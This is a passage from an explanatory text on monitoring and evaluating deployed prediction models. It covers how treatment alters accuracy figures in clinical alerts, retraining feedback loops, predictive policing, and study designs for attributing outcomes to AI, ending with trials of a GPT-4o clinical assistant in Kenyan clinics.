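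Nobody can observe CE(M) directly, so Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment's effect and the increase in how many patients receive it. Suppose no one received the treatment before the hospital deployed the model, 80 in every 1,000 patients receive it now, and it lowers each one's risk by 25 percentage points. Then CE(M) is 0.08 × −0.25, or −0.02. If some patients received the treatment before deployment, the hospital calculates the same product for that period and subtracts the result.

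The team tested the formulas on a million simulated patients under 100 simulated clinicians. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and the recorded precision about 65% below. A 65% shortfall would make a true precision of 40% look like 14%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, even when a new laboratory test also prompted more treatment.

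The simulation was an easy test in one important respect, because its clinicians based their treatment decisions only on information that the analysts could see. Real doctors also notice signs that never reach the record, such as grey skin or confusion, and are more likely to treat patients who have them. Treated patients are therefore sicker than they appear in the records, which makes the treatment look less effective than it is. If the analysts estimated a benefit of 15 points instead of 25, the corrected precision in the example would be 32%, not 40%.

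The correction therefore depends on analysts having measured everything that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, which no data can confirm. The error matters less when alerts lead to few extra treatments. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a full intensive care unit, where a model can change which patients get a bed but not how many patients get one.

The method also assumes that the model affects outcomes only through the alert and the treatment. This assumption would fail if nurses checked a patient less often because there was no alert. The method works for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a frequently updated score like Stanford's.

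A hospital could avoid estimating the treatment's effect by assuming that, without the model, patients would deteriorate as often as they did the year before. But a bad winter or a new cancer ward could make that assumption wrong, and nobody could detect the mistake from the outcomes of patients staff had already treated.

### Other ways to separate the model from the treatment

The most direct alternative is to withhold alerts for a random sample of flagged patients. Staff then treat these patients as they would have without the model, so the hospital can measure the model's true precision from their outcomes. The hospital does not need to estimate the treatment's effect, only to make sure that staff do not learn the hidden scores in some other way.

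Ansari and colleagues object that once an alert is part of normal care, patients without it may be at risk or receive less than their share of attention. In the example, estimating a precision of 40% to within ten percentage points requires hiding the alerts for about 92 flagged patients. If the alerts would have prevented half of the deteriorations in this group, about 18 people would deteriorate unnecessarily.

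This objection is weaker when nobody knows whether an alert helps. In Bailey's trial, patients whose alerts reached nobody did no worse than the others. Withholding alerts is easiest to defend soon after launch, before the benefit is clear, and the same comparison can then show the alert's total impact, which the next section covers. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, raise the practical objection that if a model's advice includes randomness, clinicians who see different predictions for two similar patients may stop trusting it.

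Another option is to adjust for treatment by adding it to the model as an input. This works if treated and untreated patients are comparable after accounting for the model's other inputs, but they rarely are. Because sicker patients receive more treatment, an ordinary model learns that treatment is associated with deterioration and raises its risk estimate for anyone who has been treated. If the treatment then works, the gap between prediction and outcome grows.

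A hospital could also leave treated patients out when it evaluates the model. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the simple approach, because treatment hasn't changed the remaining patients' outcomes. But the flagged patients whom staff choose not to treat are probably the ones who seem least ill, so few of them will deteriorate and the model will again look worse than it is.

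*Causal monitoring* tries to account for how staff choose whom to treat. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) apply it to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one.

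The analysts weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of receiving the care that patient received. For example, if patients have a one-in-five chance of going without a follow-up appointment, each one who goes without counts five times. The extra weight represents four similar patients who had an appointment, because their outcomes without one cannot be observed. The analysts then enter the weighted results into a CUSUM chart like those in the previous section.

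The hospital can set these chances itself by assigning follow-ups partly at random. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from ordinary records, assume that it has measured every reason for a clinician's choice, and spend an initial period learning how clinicians respond to the model.

Weighting also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of each option. A good model can undermine this condition if clinicians trust its predictions so much that they follow up with every high-risk patient. Analysts then have no high-risk patients without a follow-up to count.

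To get round this, Feng and colleagues also tried a chart without such weights. It signals when predictions are overconfident for any group of patients, given the care they received. In simulations of 12 kinds of decline, it was consistently the most likely to detect the problem among the charts that accounted for treatment. An ordinary chart of recorded results was the fastest when the model worsened for everyone, largely because treatment had already lowered the recorded precision, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

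Randomising follow-ups sped up detection when the model got worse for patients who had a follow-up, but slowed it when the model got worse for patients who didn't, because randomising left fewer patients without one.

A drawback of the overconfidence chart is that it is sensitive enough to react to a small group, or to a fault that was there from the start, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that the model's performance has declined. Ansari and colleagues add that charts of this kind show whether performance has changed but not by how much.

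| Approach | What it assumes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues' correction | Analysts have measured every shared cause of treatment and outcome, and the model works only through alerts | Nobody can test the first assumption |
| Withholding alerts at random | Staff do not learn the hidden scores | Some patients may lose a benefit |
| Adding treatment to the model | Treated and untreated patients are otherwise comparable | They usually differ, which can worsen the predictions |
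| Causal monitoring with randomised treatment | The hospital knows each patient's chance of each option | Chance influences patients' care |
| Causal monitoring with ordinary records | Analysts have measured every shared cause of treatment and outcome | Nobody can test this |

The two teams judge the recorded negative predictive value differently because they are measuring different things. Feng and colleagues, who say it is too high, want to know how often a low-risk prediction would be right if all such patients received the same care, for example no follow-up. Clinicians tend to omit follow-up for the safest patients, so the recorded results look too good. Ansari and colleagues, who say the figure is correct, ask how unflagged patients fare under the care they would have received anyway.

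For an alert that is already part of normal care, a sensible compromise is to calculate the corrected precision for a range of plausible treatment effects. In the example, benefits of 15 to 30 percentage points would give a precision of 32% to 44%. If 32% is acceptable, the recorded precision of 20% is not a reason for the hospital to withdraw the model.

### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

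Performativity can also hide harm. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) is a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the better forecasts. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the people it would help.

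To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients in each group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths but makes the model look more accurate. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than others, and withholding treatment from them increased the difference. In their own numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not unusually strong.

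A change in AUC can still be informative if the hospital knows what care patients received before. The researchers worked this out for a simple case with two groups of patients, where the mix of patients stays the same. Staff start by treating either everyone or no one, then change the care of only one group.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
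| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A new alert that prompts a new treatment for high-risk patients belongs in the last row, where a fall in AUC is a good sign. Few hospitals fit these conditions exactly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals adopted without a proper trial, and do not recommend it as a routine test for new ones.

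*Calibration* is another common measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 20% of those patients survive under the new policy, so a calibration check would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good, because a treatment that saved lives would also make the model miscalibrated.

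Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it to choose treatments, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. A hospital that insisted on stable calibration would therefore select models that do not change patients' outcomes.

Doctors faced this problem long before machine learning. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. Nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered, so the doctors cannot discover which signs misled them.

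The difficulty remains even when the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. For example, a patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors withdrew treatment after the prediction. The prediction did no harm, but the death is still not evidence that it was accurate.

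### Retraining on altered records

Retraining is a common response to declining accuracy, but it can make such errors persist. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital offers ECMO, a treatment that uses a machine to add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. In this example, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant.

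Between 2020 and 2025, these patients do not receive ECMO, and they die. The hospital retrains the model on the new records, and it now gives such patients a 0% chance of survival. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the records contain no such patients who received it.

When staff prevent the predicted event, retraining has the opposite effect. Of the 100 flagged patients, 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Suppose staff treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher, so that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by half a point. After each round, the hospital retrains the model on that round's outcomes.

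| Round | Predicted risk | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | 30 |
| 3 | 30% | 25 |
| 4 | 25% | 27 or 28 |

The predicted and actual rates of deterioration both settle at about 27%. The model is then accurate, but about 27 patients deteriorate instead of the 20 under the original model. Retraining lowered the predicted risk because staff had been preventing harm, and staff then did less to prevent it.

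Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining such a model returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point when

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes. The numbers γ and β describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce. Roughly, γ measures how sharply the loss increases as the model moves away from its best fit, and β measures how strongly changes in the data or the model can alter the direction of training. If people don't react too strongly to a small change in the model, each round of retraining moves the model less than the round before.

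In the hospital example, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If each point of predicted risk lowered the actual risk by a full point, ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. A prediction of 40% would lead staff to prevent every deterioration. The retrained model would then predict no risk, so staff would stop treating, 40 patients would deteriorate, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely.

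*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts how later researchers found other conditions under which retraining settles on a stable model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the largest average error once people have reacted to it. A hospital whose model stops changing has therefore learned little about the model's quality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking for stability takes only one more round of training, whereas finding the model with the smallest error requires knowing how people would react to every alternative.

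When a forecast affects what it predicts, the forecast with the smallest error is not necessarily the best one for people. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is a 77% chance of heads, and it is correct. A forecast of 90% is exaggerated, since the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time, but its average squared error is lower because the coin has become more predictable. They also describe a bank that charges high interest to customers who seem likely to default, which makes default more likely. The bank could in principle make its predictions more accurate by ruining its riskiest customers.

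The theory also assumes that the data respond only to the current model. In hospitals, however, patient records stay in the system for years, including outcomes that earlier models altered. Two teams have simulated how this could affect clinical models.

Adam and colleagues studied self-fulfilling forecasts using records from 31,269 intensive care stays. They assumed that whenever their model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, the patient received only comfort care and died. They then retrained the model on the altered outcomes. When doctors always trusted the model, the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die rose with each update.

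The AUC stayed almost level while this happened because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed. But the cut-off above which the model predicted death moved down, so it included more and more patients who would have lived. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed this.

The team also compared updated models with one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. Without the feedback loop, the old model did much worse than the updated ones, but with the loop it did better. Retraining on only the most recent year's data, which can be a good way to keep up with drift, was one of the worst choices because a larger share of that data was corrupted. The damage was much smaller when doctors were more sceptical of the model.

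These results show the direction of the effect better than its size. In practice, some patients wrongly predicted to die would still receive treatment, and others would survive without it.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used data from 130,000 patients to study how successful treatment affects models that predict death. One test assumed that staff prevented death in just 5% of the cases where a model had correctly predicted it. After one retraining, the model's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model that had no effect on care. Its specificity was 27% instead of 44%, so it would have raised false alarms for many more survivors.

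The drop is large for so few prevented deaths partly because the researchers also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly marked as safe were harmed by staff neglect. If about one patient in ten dies, as in Adam and colleagues' data, this neglect changes roughly as many outcomes as the successful treatments do. The researchers also kept the altered outcomes in the records when they evaluated the retrained model, so part of the drop may reflect misleading labels rather than worse predictions.

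One model can also spoil the data for another, whose developers might not know the first exists. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicted acute kidney injury, then trained a second model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When the first model's alerts prevented half of the outcomes they could have, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

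The team tried recording whether staff had acted on each patient's prediction, and tried excluding patients from retraining if staff had. Both remedies helped somewhat, but neither fully restored performance, and neither made a noticeable difference to the second model when staff acted on many predictions. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which patients a model's predictions have affected. They would need this record to apply either remedy or to estimate how many treatments an alert had added, though the record alone would not repair the data.

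### Predictive policing

Police forces that use software to decide where to patrol face a similar problem, because officers mostly discover crime in the places they visit. Ensign and colleagues analysed this in 2018 with an *urn model*, which Adam and colleagues summarise. The urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two districts. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes later patrols there more likely.

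Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 30% of the time in district A and 20% of the time in district B, and the urn starts with ten balls for each. A force that divided its patrols in proportion to these rates would send 60% of them to A. In the urn, A gains both from having more crime and from receiving more patrols. Leaving chance aside, by the time B has 1,000 balls, A has 10,000 and receives 91% of the patrols. In the long run, A receives nearly all of them, however small the difference in crime.

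The software would seem to be working well, since police would keep finding crime where it sent them. They would find little crime in B because they were hardly ever there.

The weighting used in causal monitoring could reduce this bias. If B receives a tenth of the patrols, each crime discovered there would count ten times. But once patrols in B stop, there are no discoveries to weight. Similarly, analysts cannot learn how high-risk patients fare without treatment if all of them are treated.

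The urn model leaves out residents' crime reports, which can reveal crimes that patrols miss. It also leaves out deterrence. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols may discourage crime. If they do, the police will find less crime where they patrol, and the forecast that sent them there will look wrong because it helped prevent the crime it predicted. A force that sees few crimes in a patrolled district therefore cannot tell from its own records whether it prevented them or went to the wrong place.

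### When the standard itself changes

General-purpose chatbots may change the values by which people judge them, as well as the data. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, calls this *performative target shift*. For example, widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let it act on its own. This is a possibility Großmann describes, not a measured effect.

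If people become more accepting of how a chatbot behaves, the company that runs it could see user approval rise even though the behaviour hasn't changed. Comparing long-standing users with new ones might reveal only part of this shift, because people who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it, and new users' attitudes may have changed along with the rest of society's.

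## How can a change in outcomes be attributed to the AI?

Correcting an AI's accuracy figures for the effects of treatment does not show a hospital whether the AI saves lives. Suppose 10% of high-risk patients died in the year before the hospital introduced an AI alert and 8% died in the year after. The alert may have prevented some deaths, but so may extra nurses, a new intensive care unit or a mild winter. To attribute the change to the alert, evaluators have to estimate the counterfactual, which here is the share of the second year's high-risk patients who would have died without it.

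Nobody can directly observe how much of a change in outcomes the AI caused, so evaluators estimate what would have happened without it by looking at other patients, or at the same hospital at another time. Study designs differ mainly in how they choose this comparison and in what must be true for it to be fair.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Introducing an AI system usually means changing other things too. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) evaluated software that suggests how British general practices should handle patients' online requests. To prepare for the software, the project replaced eight urgency labels based on time, such as "24-hour", with three descriptive ones: "urgent", "soon" and "routine". Each old label had a new equivalent, so the share of requests at each level should have stayed about the same, but it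 shifted significantly even with no algorithm involved. Anyone comparing decisions before and after the whole project could have attributed the effect of the new labels to the AI.

The launch also slipped from spring to late autumn 2023, which pushed the evaluation into the busy winter. Wilson and colleagues had only before-and-after data. They found possible time savings and no evidence that decisions had become more accurate, but the season could have affected both results.

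Model updates cause a similar problem, because figures from March and September may come from different versions of the model. Some effects are also too small or too slow to detect easily. A half-point fall in mortality can be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation, and a cancer screening tool may take years to affect deaths.

Companies also struggle to attribute changes in outcomes to their models. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. In four of the groups, participants said their teams tracked outcomes such as customer satisfaction, sales or prevented losses. Those who tried to link these figures to a new model found it nearly impossible, because the effects were small and the software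 and the market kept changing. One participant complained that business results are "only observed all the way at the end".

In two of Leest and colleagues' sessions, teams had set aside a small *holdout group* of customers, for whom the model makes predictions but the company doesn't act on them. Comparing these customers with the rest shows what acting on the predictions changed. In two other sessions, teams said they couldn't withhold action because of regulation or business risk. Less experienced teams tended to prioritize building models over running experiments. Leest and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts, so their findings are better evidence of why attribution fails than of how often it fails.

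A small holdout withholds a useful service from fewer customers, but it also limits what a company can learn. If 1,000 customers are in the holdout and 99,000 are not, and about 10% of customers leave each year, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' departure rates is nearly two percentage points. The company could easily fail to detect the effect of a model that kept one customer in a hundred from leaving.

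### Randomising access, timing or encouragement

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the AI, including things nobody has measured. Both groups also go through the same winter and the same reforms. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends considering randomised designs first, partly because staff can switch a digital tool on for some people and off for others.

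The simplest version randomises individuals. A hospital might show alerts for half of its patients, chosen at random. This works if one patient's assignment doesn't affect another's care. But a nurse who sees alerts for some patients may learn to spot the same warning signs in the rest, which would make the alert look less useful than it is.

*Cluster randomisation* reduces this mixing by assigning clinicians, wards or hospitals rather than individual patients. It requires more patients, and with only a few clusters, chance can leave the groups unequal. In a trial with four hospitals, the two best could easily both receive the AI.

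Even a well-run trial can lead to the wrong conclusion if it measures the wrong thing. In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, a department randomly gives some grant officers software that flags possible fraud. Each group assesses about 20,000 applications. Officers with the software reject 10% and the others reject 5%, so the software leads to about 1,000 extra rejections. The department cannot tell directly which rejections were correct, so it looks at appeals and finds that applicants successfully appeal the same share of rejections in both groups.

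Officers using the software may have rejected more legitimate applications even if the same share of rejections was overturned in both groups, because they rejected twice as many applications overall. If applicants overturned 5% of rejections in each group, 50 would have won their appeals without the software and 100 with it. The equal share therefore doesn't support the guidance's inference that the software did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications. The trial shows that the software caused the extra rejections, but not that all of them were justified.

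A hospital that intends to give every ward the alert can instead randomise the order in which wards receive it. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, a few wards start each month until all of them have it. Most of the data with the AI come from later months, so analysts compare wards within the same month to separate its effect from other changes over time. They also assume that wards still waiting for the alert do not change their habits in anticipation. Once the last ward has started, no wards without the alert remain for comparison, so the design is poor at detecting effects that appear slowly.

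If everyone already has access, evaluators can randomise encouragement, for example by training a random half of the nurses to use the alert. Suppose trained nurses use it for 60% of patients and untrained nurses for 20%, and mortality is 9.6% among the trained nurses' patients and 10% among the untrained nurses' patients. The training changed the care of 40% of patients and lowered overall mortality by 0.4 percentage points, so using the alert lowered mortality among those patients by 0.4 points divided by 40%, or one percentage point.

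This calculation assumes that the training affects patients only through the alert. If the course also reminded nurses to count breaths properly, the estimate of the alert's effect would include the benefit of the reminder. The calculation also assumes that the training did not discourage any nurses from using the alert. The estimate does not apply to patients whose nurses would have used the alert anyway, or would never have used it.

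Critics of conventional trials also point out that the model may change before the results arrive. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) suggests *adaptive platform trials*, in which several versions run under one protocol. New versions can join as separate groups, and old ones can leave. Each version then needs its own patients, so frequent updates leave little data on any of them. A hospital could instead evaluate the service as a whole, including its updates. A buyer could then learn whether the product helps, but not which version helped.

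### When the AI affects the comparison group

All of these designs can fail if the AI also affects people who do not have it, a problem called *interference*. Suppose two wards of equal size share one rapid response team, and mortality is 10% in both. After one ward starts using alerts, the team spends more time there. Mortality falls to 9% in that ward and rises to 10.5% in the other.

The measured difference is 1.5 points, but mortality across the hospital has fallen by only 0.25 points. Most of the apparent benefit came from moving the team's attention away from the comparison ward. If the hospital gave every ward the alert, no ward would be left to take attention from, and even the small gain might disappear.

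Interference can also hide a benefit. Doctors who rotate between wards may take better habits with them, which improves care in the comparison group and narrows the difference between the groups. Randomising whole hospitals, each with its own response team, avoids much of this problem but is one of the most expensive designs.

### The cost of precision

The number of people that a trial needs in each group, n, depends mostly on the size of the effect it is looking for:

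n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the AI. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a fall from 10% to 9%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1719/0.0001, or about 13,500 patients in each group.

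| Mortality falls from 10% to | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| 8% | 3,200 |
| 9% | 13,500 |
| 9.5% | 55,200 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. Randomised encouragement dilutes the effect, so it also requires more patients. Detecting the 0.4-point difference in the nurses example would take about 87,000 patients in each group.

Randomising whole wards raises the number again. Patients in one ward share nurses, equipment and routines, so their outcomes resemble one another and each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians multiply the sample by the *design effect*:

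1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per ward, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, so the trial needs about 27,000 patients in each group, or about 270 wards. Recruiting more patients from each ward reduces the number of wards needed, but at this ρ the trial still needs at least 135 in each group.

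Few hospitals could run such a trial alone, so many measure something more common than death, such as how many alerts staff answer. Improving that measure may not reduce deaths.

### Estimating the effect without randomisation

When a system is already in use, evaluators can look for a comparison that arose without a trial. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group that received the AI with the change in a group that did not. For example, if mortality fell at a hospital that introduced an AI alert, but also fell over the same period at a hospital without the alert, evaluators would subtract the second fall from the first to estimate the alert's effect.

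| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with the AI | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Hospital without the AI | 10% | 9% | −1 point |
| Difference | | | −1 point |

By this estimate, the AI lowered mortality by one point, not two. The estimate is correct only if mortality in the first hospital would also have fallen by one point without the AI, an assumption known as *common trends*. If new nurses alone would have brought that hospital's mortality down to 8.5%, the AI's true effect was half a point.

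The estimate combines four death rates, each subject to chance. With each rate based on 5,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 0.6. That interval allows for chance differences between patients, but not for an event that affects only one of the hospitals, such as an outbreak of infection. Including more hospitals in each group would reduce the effect of such an event on the estimate.

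Nobody can test the assumption directly, but it is more believable if the two groups moved in parallel for several years before the AI was introduced. Evaluators can also check an outcome that the AI should not influence. For example, if admissions for broken bones fall faster in places that use a lung-disease tool, something other than the tool is probably changing there.

The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* describes a hypothetical AI tool that warns general practitioners when patients with chronic lung disease are getting worse. The 300 practices in the pilot volunteered, so evaluators match their patients with similar patients elsewhere by age, severity of disease and other recorded characteristics. They then compare changes over time and estimate a 10% fall in hospital admissions. Matching can't account for unrecorded enthusiasm, and practices that volunteer for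 a pilot may also be improving their care in other ways.

The Stanford study of deterioration alerts used *regression discontinuity*, comparing patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. A patient who scores 66 is probably about as ill as one who scores 64, but only the first sets off an alert. The comparison is fair if staff cannot push scores over the threshold and nothing else changes at that score. If the hospital also moved patients to another ward at a score of 65, nobody could separate the effect of the move from that of the alert.

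The result applies only to patients near the cut-off and may not hold for someone who scores 95 and whose illness is obvious without software. Interference matters here too, because nurses who hurry to a patient who scores 66 may be leaving one who scores 64.

*Synthetic control* is useful when a single hospital or region adopts the AI and no other resembles it closely. Analysts compare it with a weighted average of several others, chosen to match its outcomes before the AI was introduced. Suppose mortality in two successive years was 10% and 9.6% at one hospital, 11% and 10.6% at a second, and 9% and 8.6% at a third. The average of the second and third matches the first in both years. If the first hospital then introduces the AI and its mortality falls to 8%, while the average of the other two falls to 9.2%, the estimated effect is a reduction of 1.2 percentage points.

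Two years of agreement could easily be a coincidence, so analysts need a much longer history. They must also assume that the mix would have kept matching the first hospital without the AI, that the AI did not affect the other hospitals, and that the first hospital made no other important change at the same time. The last assumption is often the hardest to defend because hospitals tend to introduce AI as part of a larger reform.

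### Tracing how the AI contributed

When there is no usable comparison group, evaluators can use *theory-based* methods, which test an explanation of how the AI is supposed to work against several kinds of evidence. In another hypothetical case in the British guidance, a department overhauls its whole website and, two months later, replaces the site's simple chatbot with one that uses a large language model. *Contribution analysis* of the new chatbot has five steps.

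1. Evaluators write down a *theory of change*, the chain of events from the AI to its intended results. Users ask questions in everyday language, receive an answer in the chat instead of a link, and so have less need to phone the call centre.
2. They measure the results, here users' satisfaction on a five-point scale and the number of calls.
3. They list other possible causes, such as the overhaul and users' existing attitudes to AI.
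4. They collect evidence on each link and each rival cause from usage records, a survey and interviews with the website team.
5. They write a *contribution narrative*, an account of how likely it is that the AI helped, then look for its weakest points and gather more evidence.

In the example, calls fall, and satisfaction rises slightly after the overhaul and more sharply after the new chatbot arrives. Each user consults the chatbot more often, and few users object to AI in public services. The evaluators conclude that the chatbot contributed to the improvement and that the other changes are unlikely to explain all of it.

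This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. People who visit the site only a few times a year may have taken more than two months to notice the better pages. More visits to the chatbot could mean that people found it useful, or that they had to return because its first answer didn't help. The department had also never updated the old chatbot with the site's new information, so some of the improvement may have come from up-to-date content rather than the language model.

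A trial could have settled much of this. Users log in before they chat, so the department could have randomly given half of them an updated version of the old chatbot for a few weeks. Contribution analysis is most valuable when such a trial is impossible.

Evaluators use *realist evaluation* to learn for whom an intervention works and in what circumstances. They begin with a hypothesis in the form "context + mechanism = outcome", check whether the mechanism operates in different contexts, and revise the hypothesis. Fosset and colleagues describe an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting made some images unusable, and slow internet connections delayed the nurses' work. A realist evaluator might propose that the system finds more disease (outcome) by giving nurses an immediate result (mechanism),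 but only in clinics with good lighting and a fast connection (context). The evaluator could test this hypothesis by comparing clinics with and without these conditions.

In *outcome harvesting*, evaluators collect reports of anything that has changed, describe each change precisely, and work backwards to see whether the AI contributed to it. For example, if call-centre staff notice more people asking about the wrong form, evaluators could search the chatbot's records for the advice those people received. The method can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but it misses changes that nobody noticed and cannot show how common a problem is.

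None of these methods shows how large an effect is. The chatbot's contribution narrative fits either a 2% or a 20% fall in calls, and the department needs to know which before deciding whether the chatbot is worth its cost. A trial might show that calls fell by 8% but not why, which makes it hard to predict the effect on another website. Where possible, evaluators should therefore run a trial to measure the effect and use interviews and usage records to explain it.

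*Evaluating AI in Social Programs* (Loy and Bantry-White, 2026) proposes six additions for AI to the framework that Britain's main health research funders use for *complex interventions*, which are programmes with many interacting parts whose effects depend on the setting. Evaluators would anticipate uncertain effects, address ethics explicitly, keep measuring impact, involve affected people in the design, study how AI changes professional work, and record how staff adapt or resist it. The last addition is particularly useful for attribution, because a conventional trial might treat a social worker's decision to override the software as a failure to follow the protocol, even though the override may have prevented harm to a client. The proposal is conceptual and does not make the size of an effect any easier to estimate.

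### The Kenyan clinical assistant

Recent field studies show that better outputs do not always lead to better outcomes. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes, tests, diagnosis and prescriptions during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

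Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

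The physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Because the tool also prompts clinicians to complete their notes, part of the fall in errors may reflect better records rather than better care. Almost all of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 of the company's clinics to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations and again preferred the records from the AI group. The odds of a treatment plan receiving a higher rating were 71% greater in that group.

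The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

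The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, perhaps because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

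Better records did not clearly lead to better health, for several plausible reasons. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the tool, so there was little room to improve. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

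Clinicians also did not always act on the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

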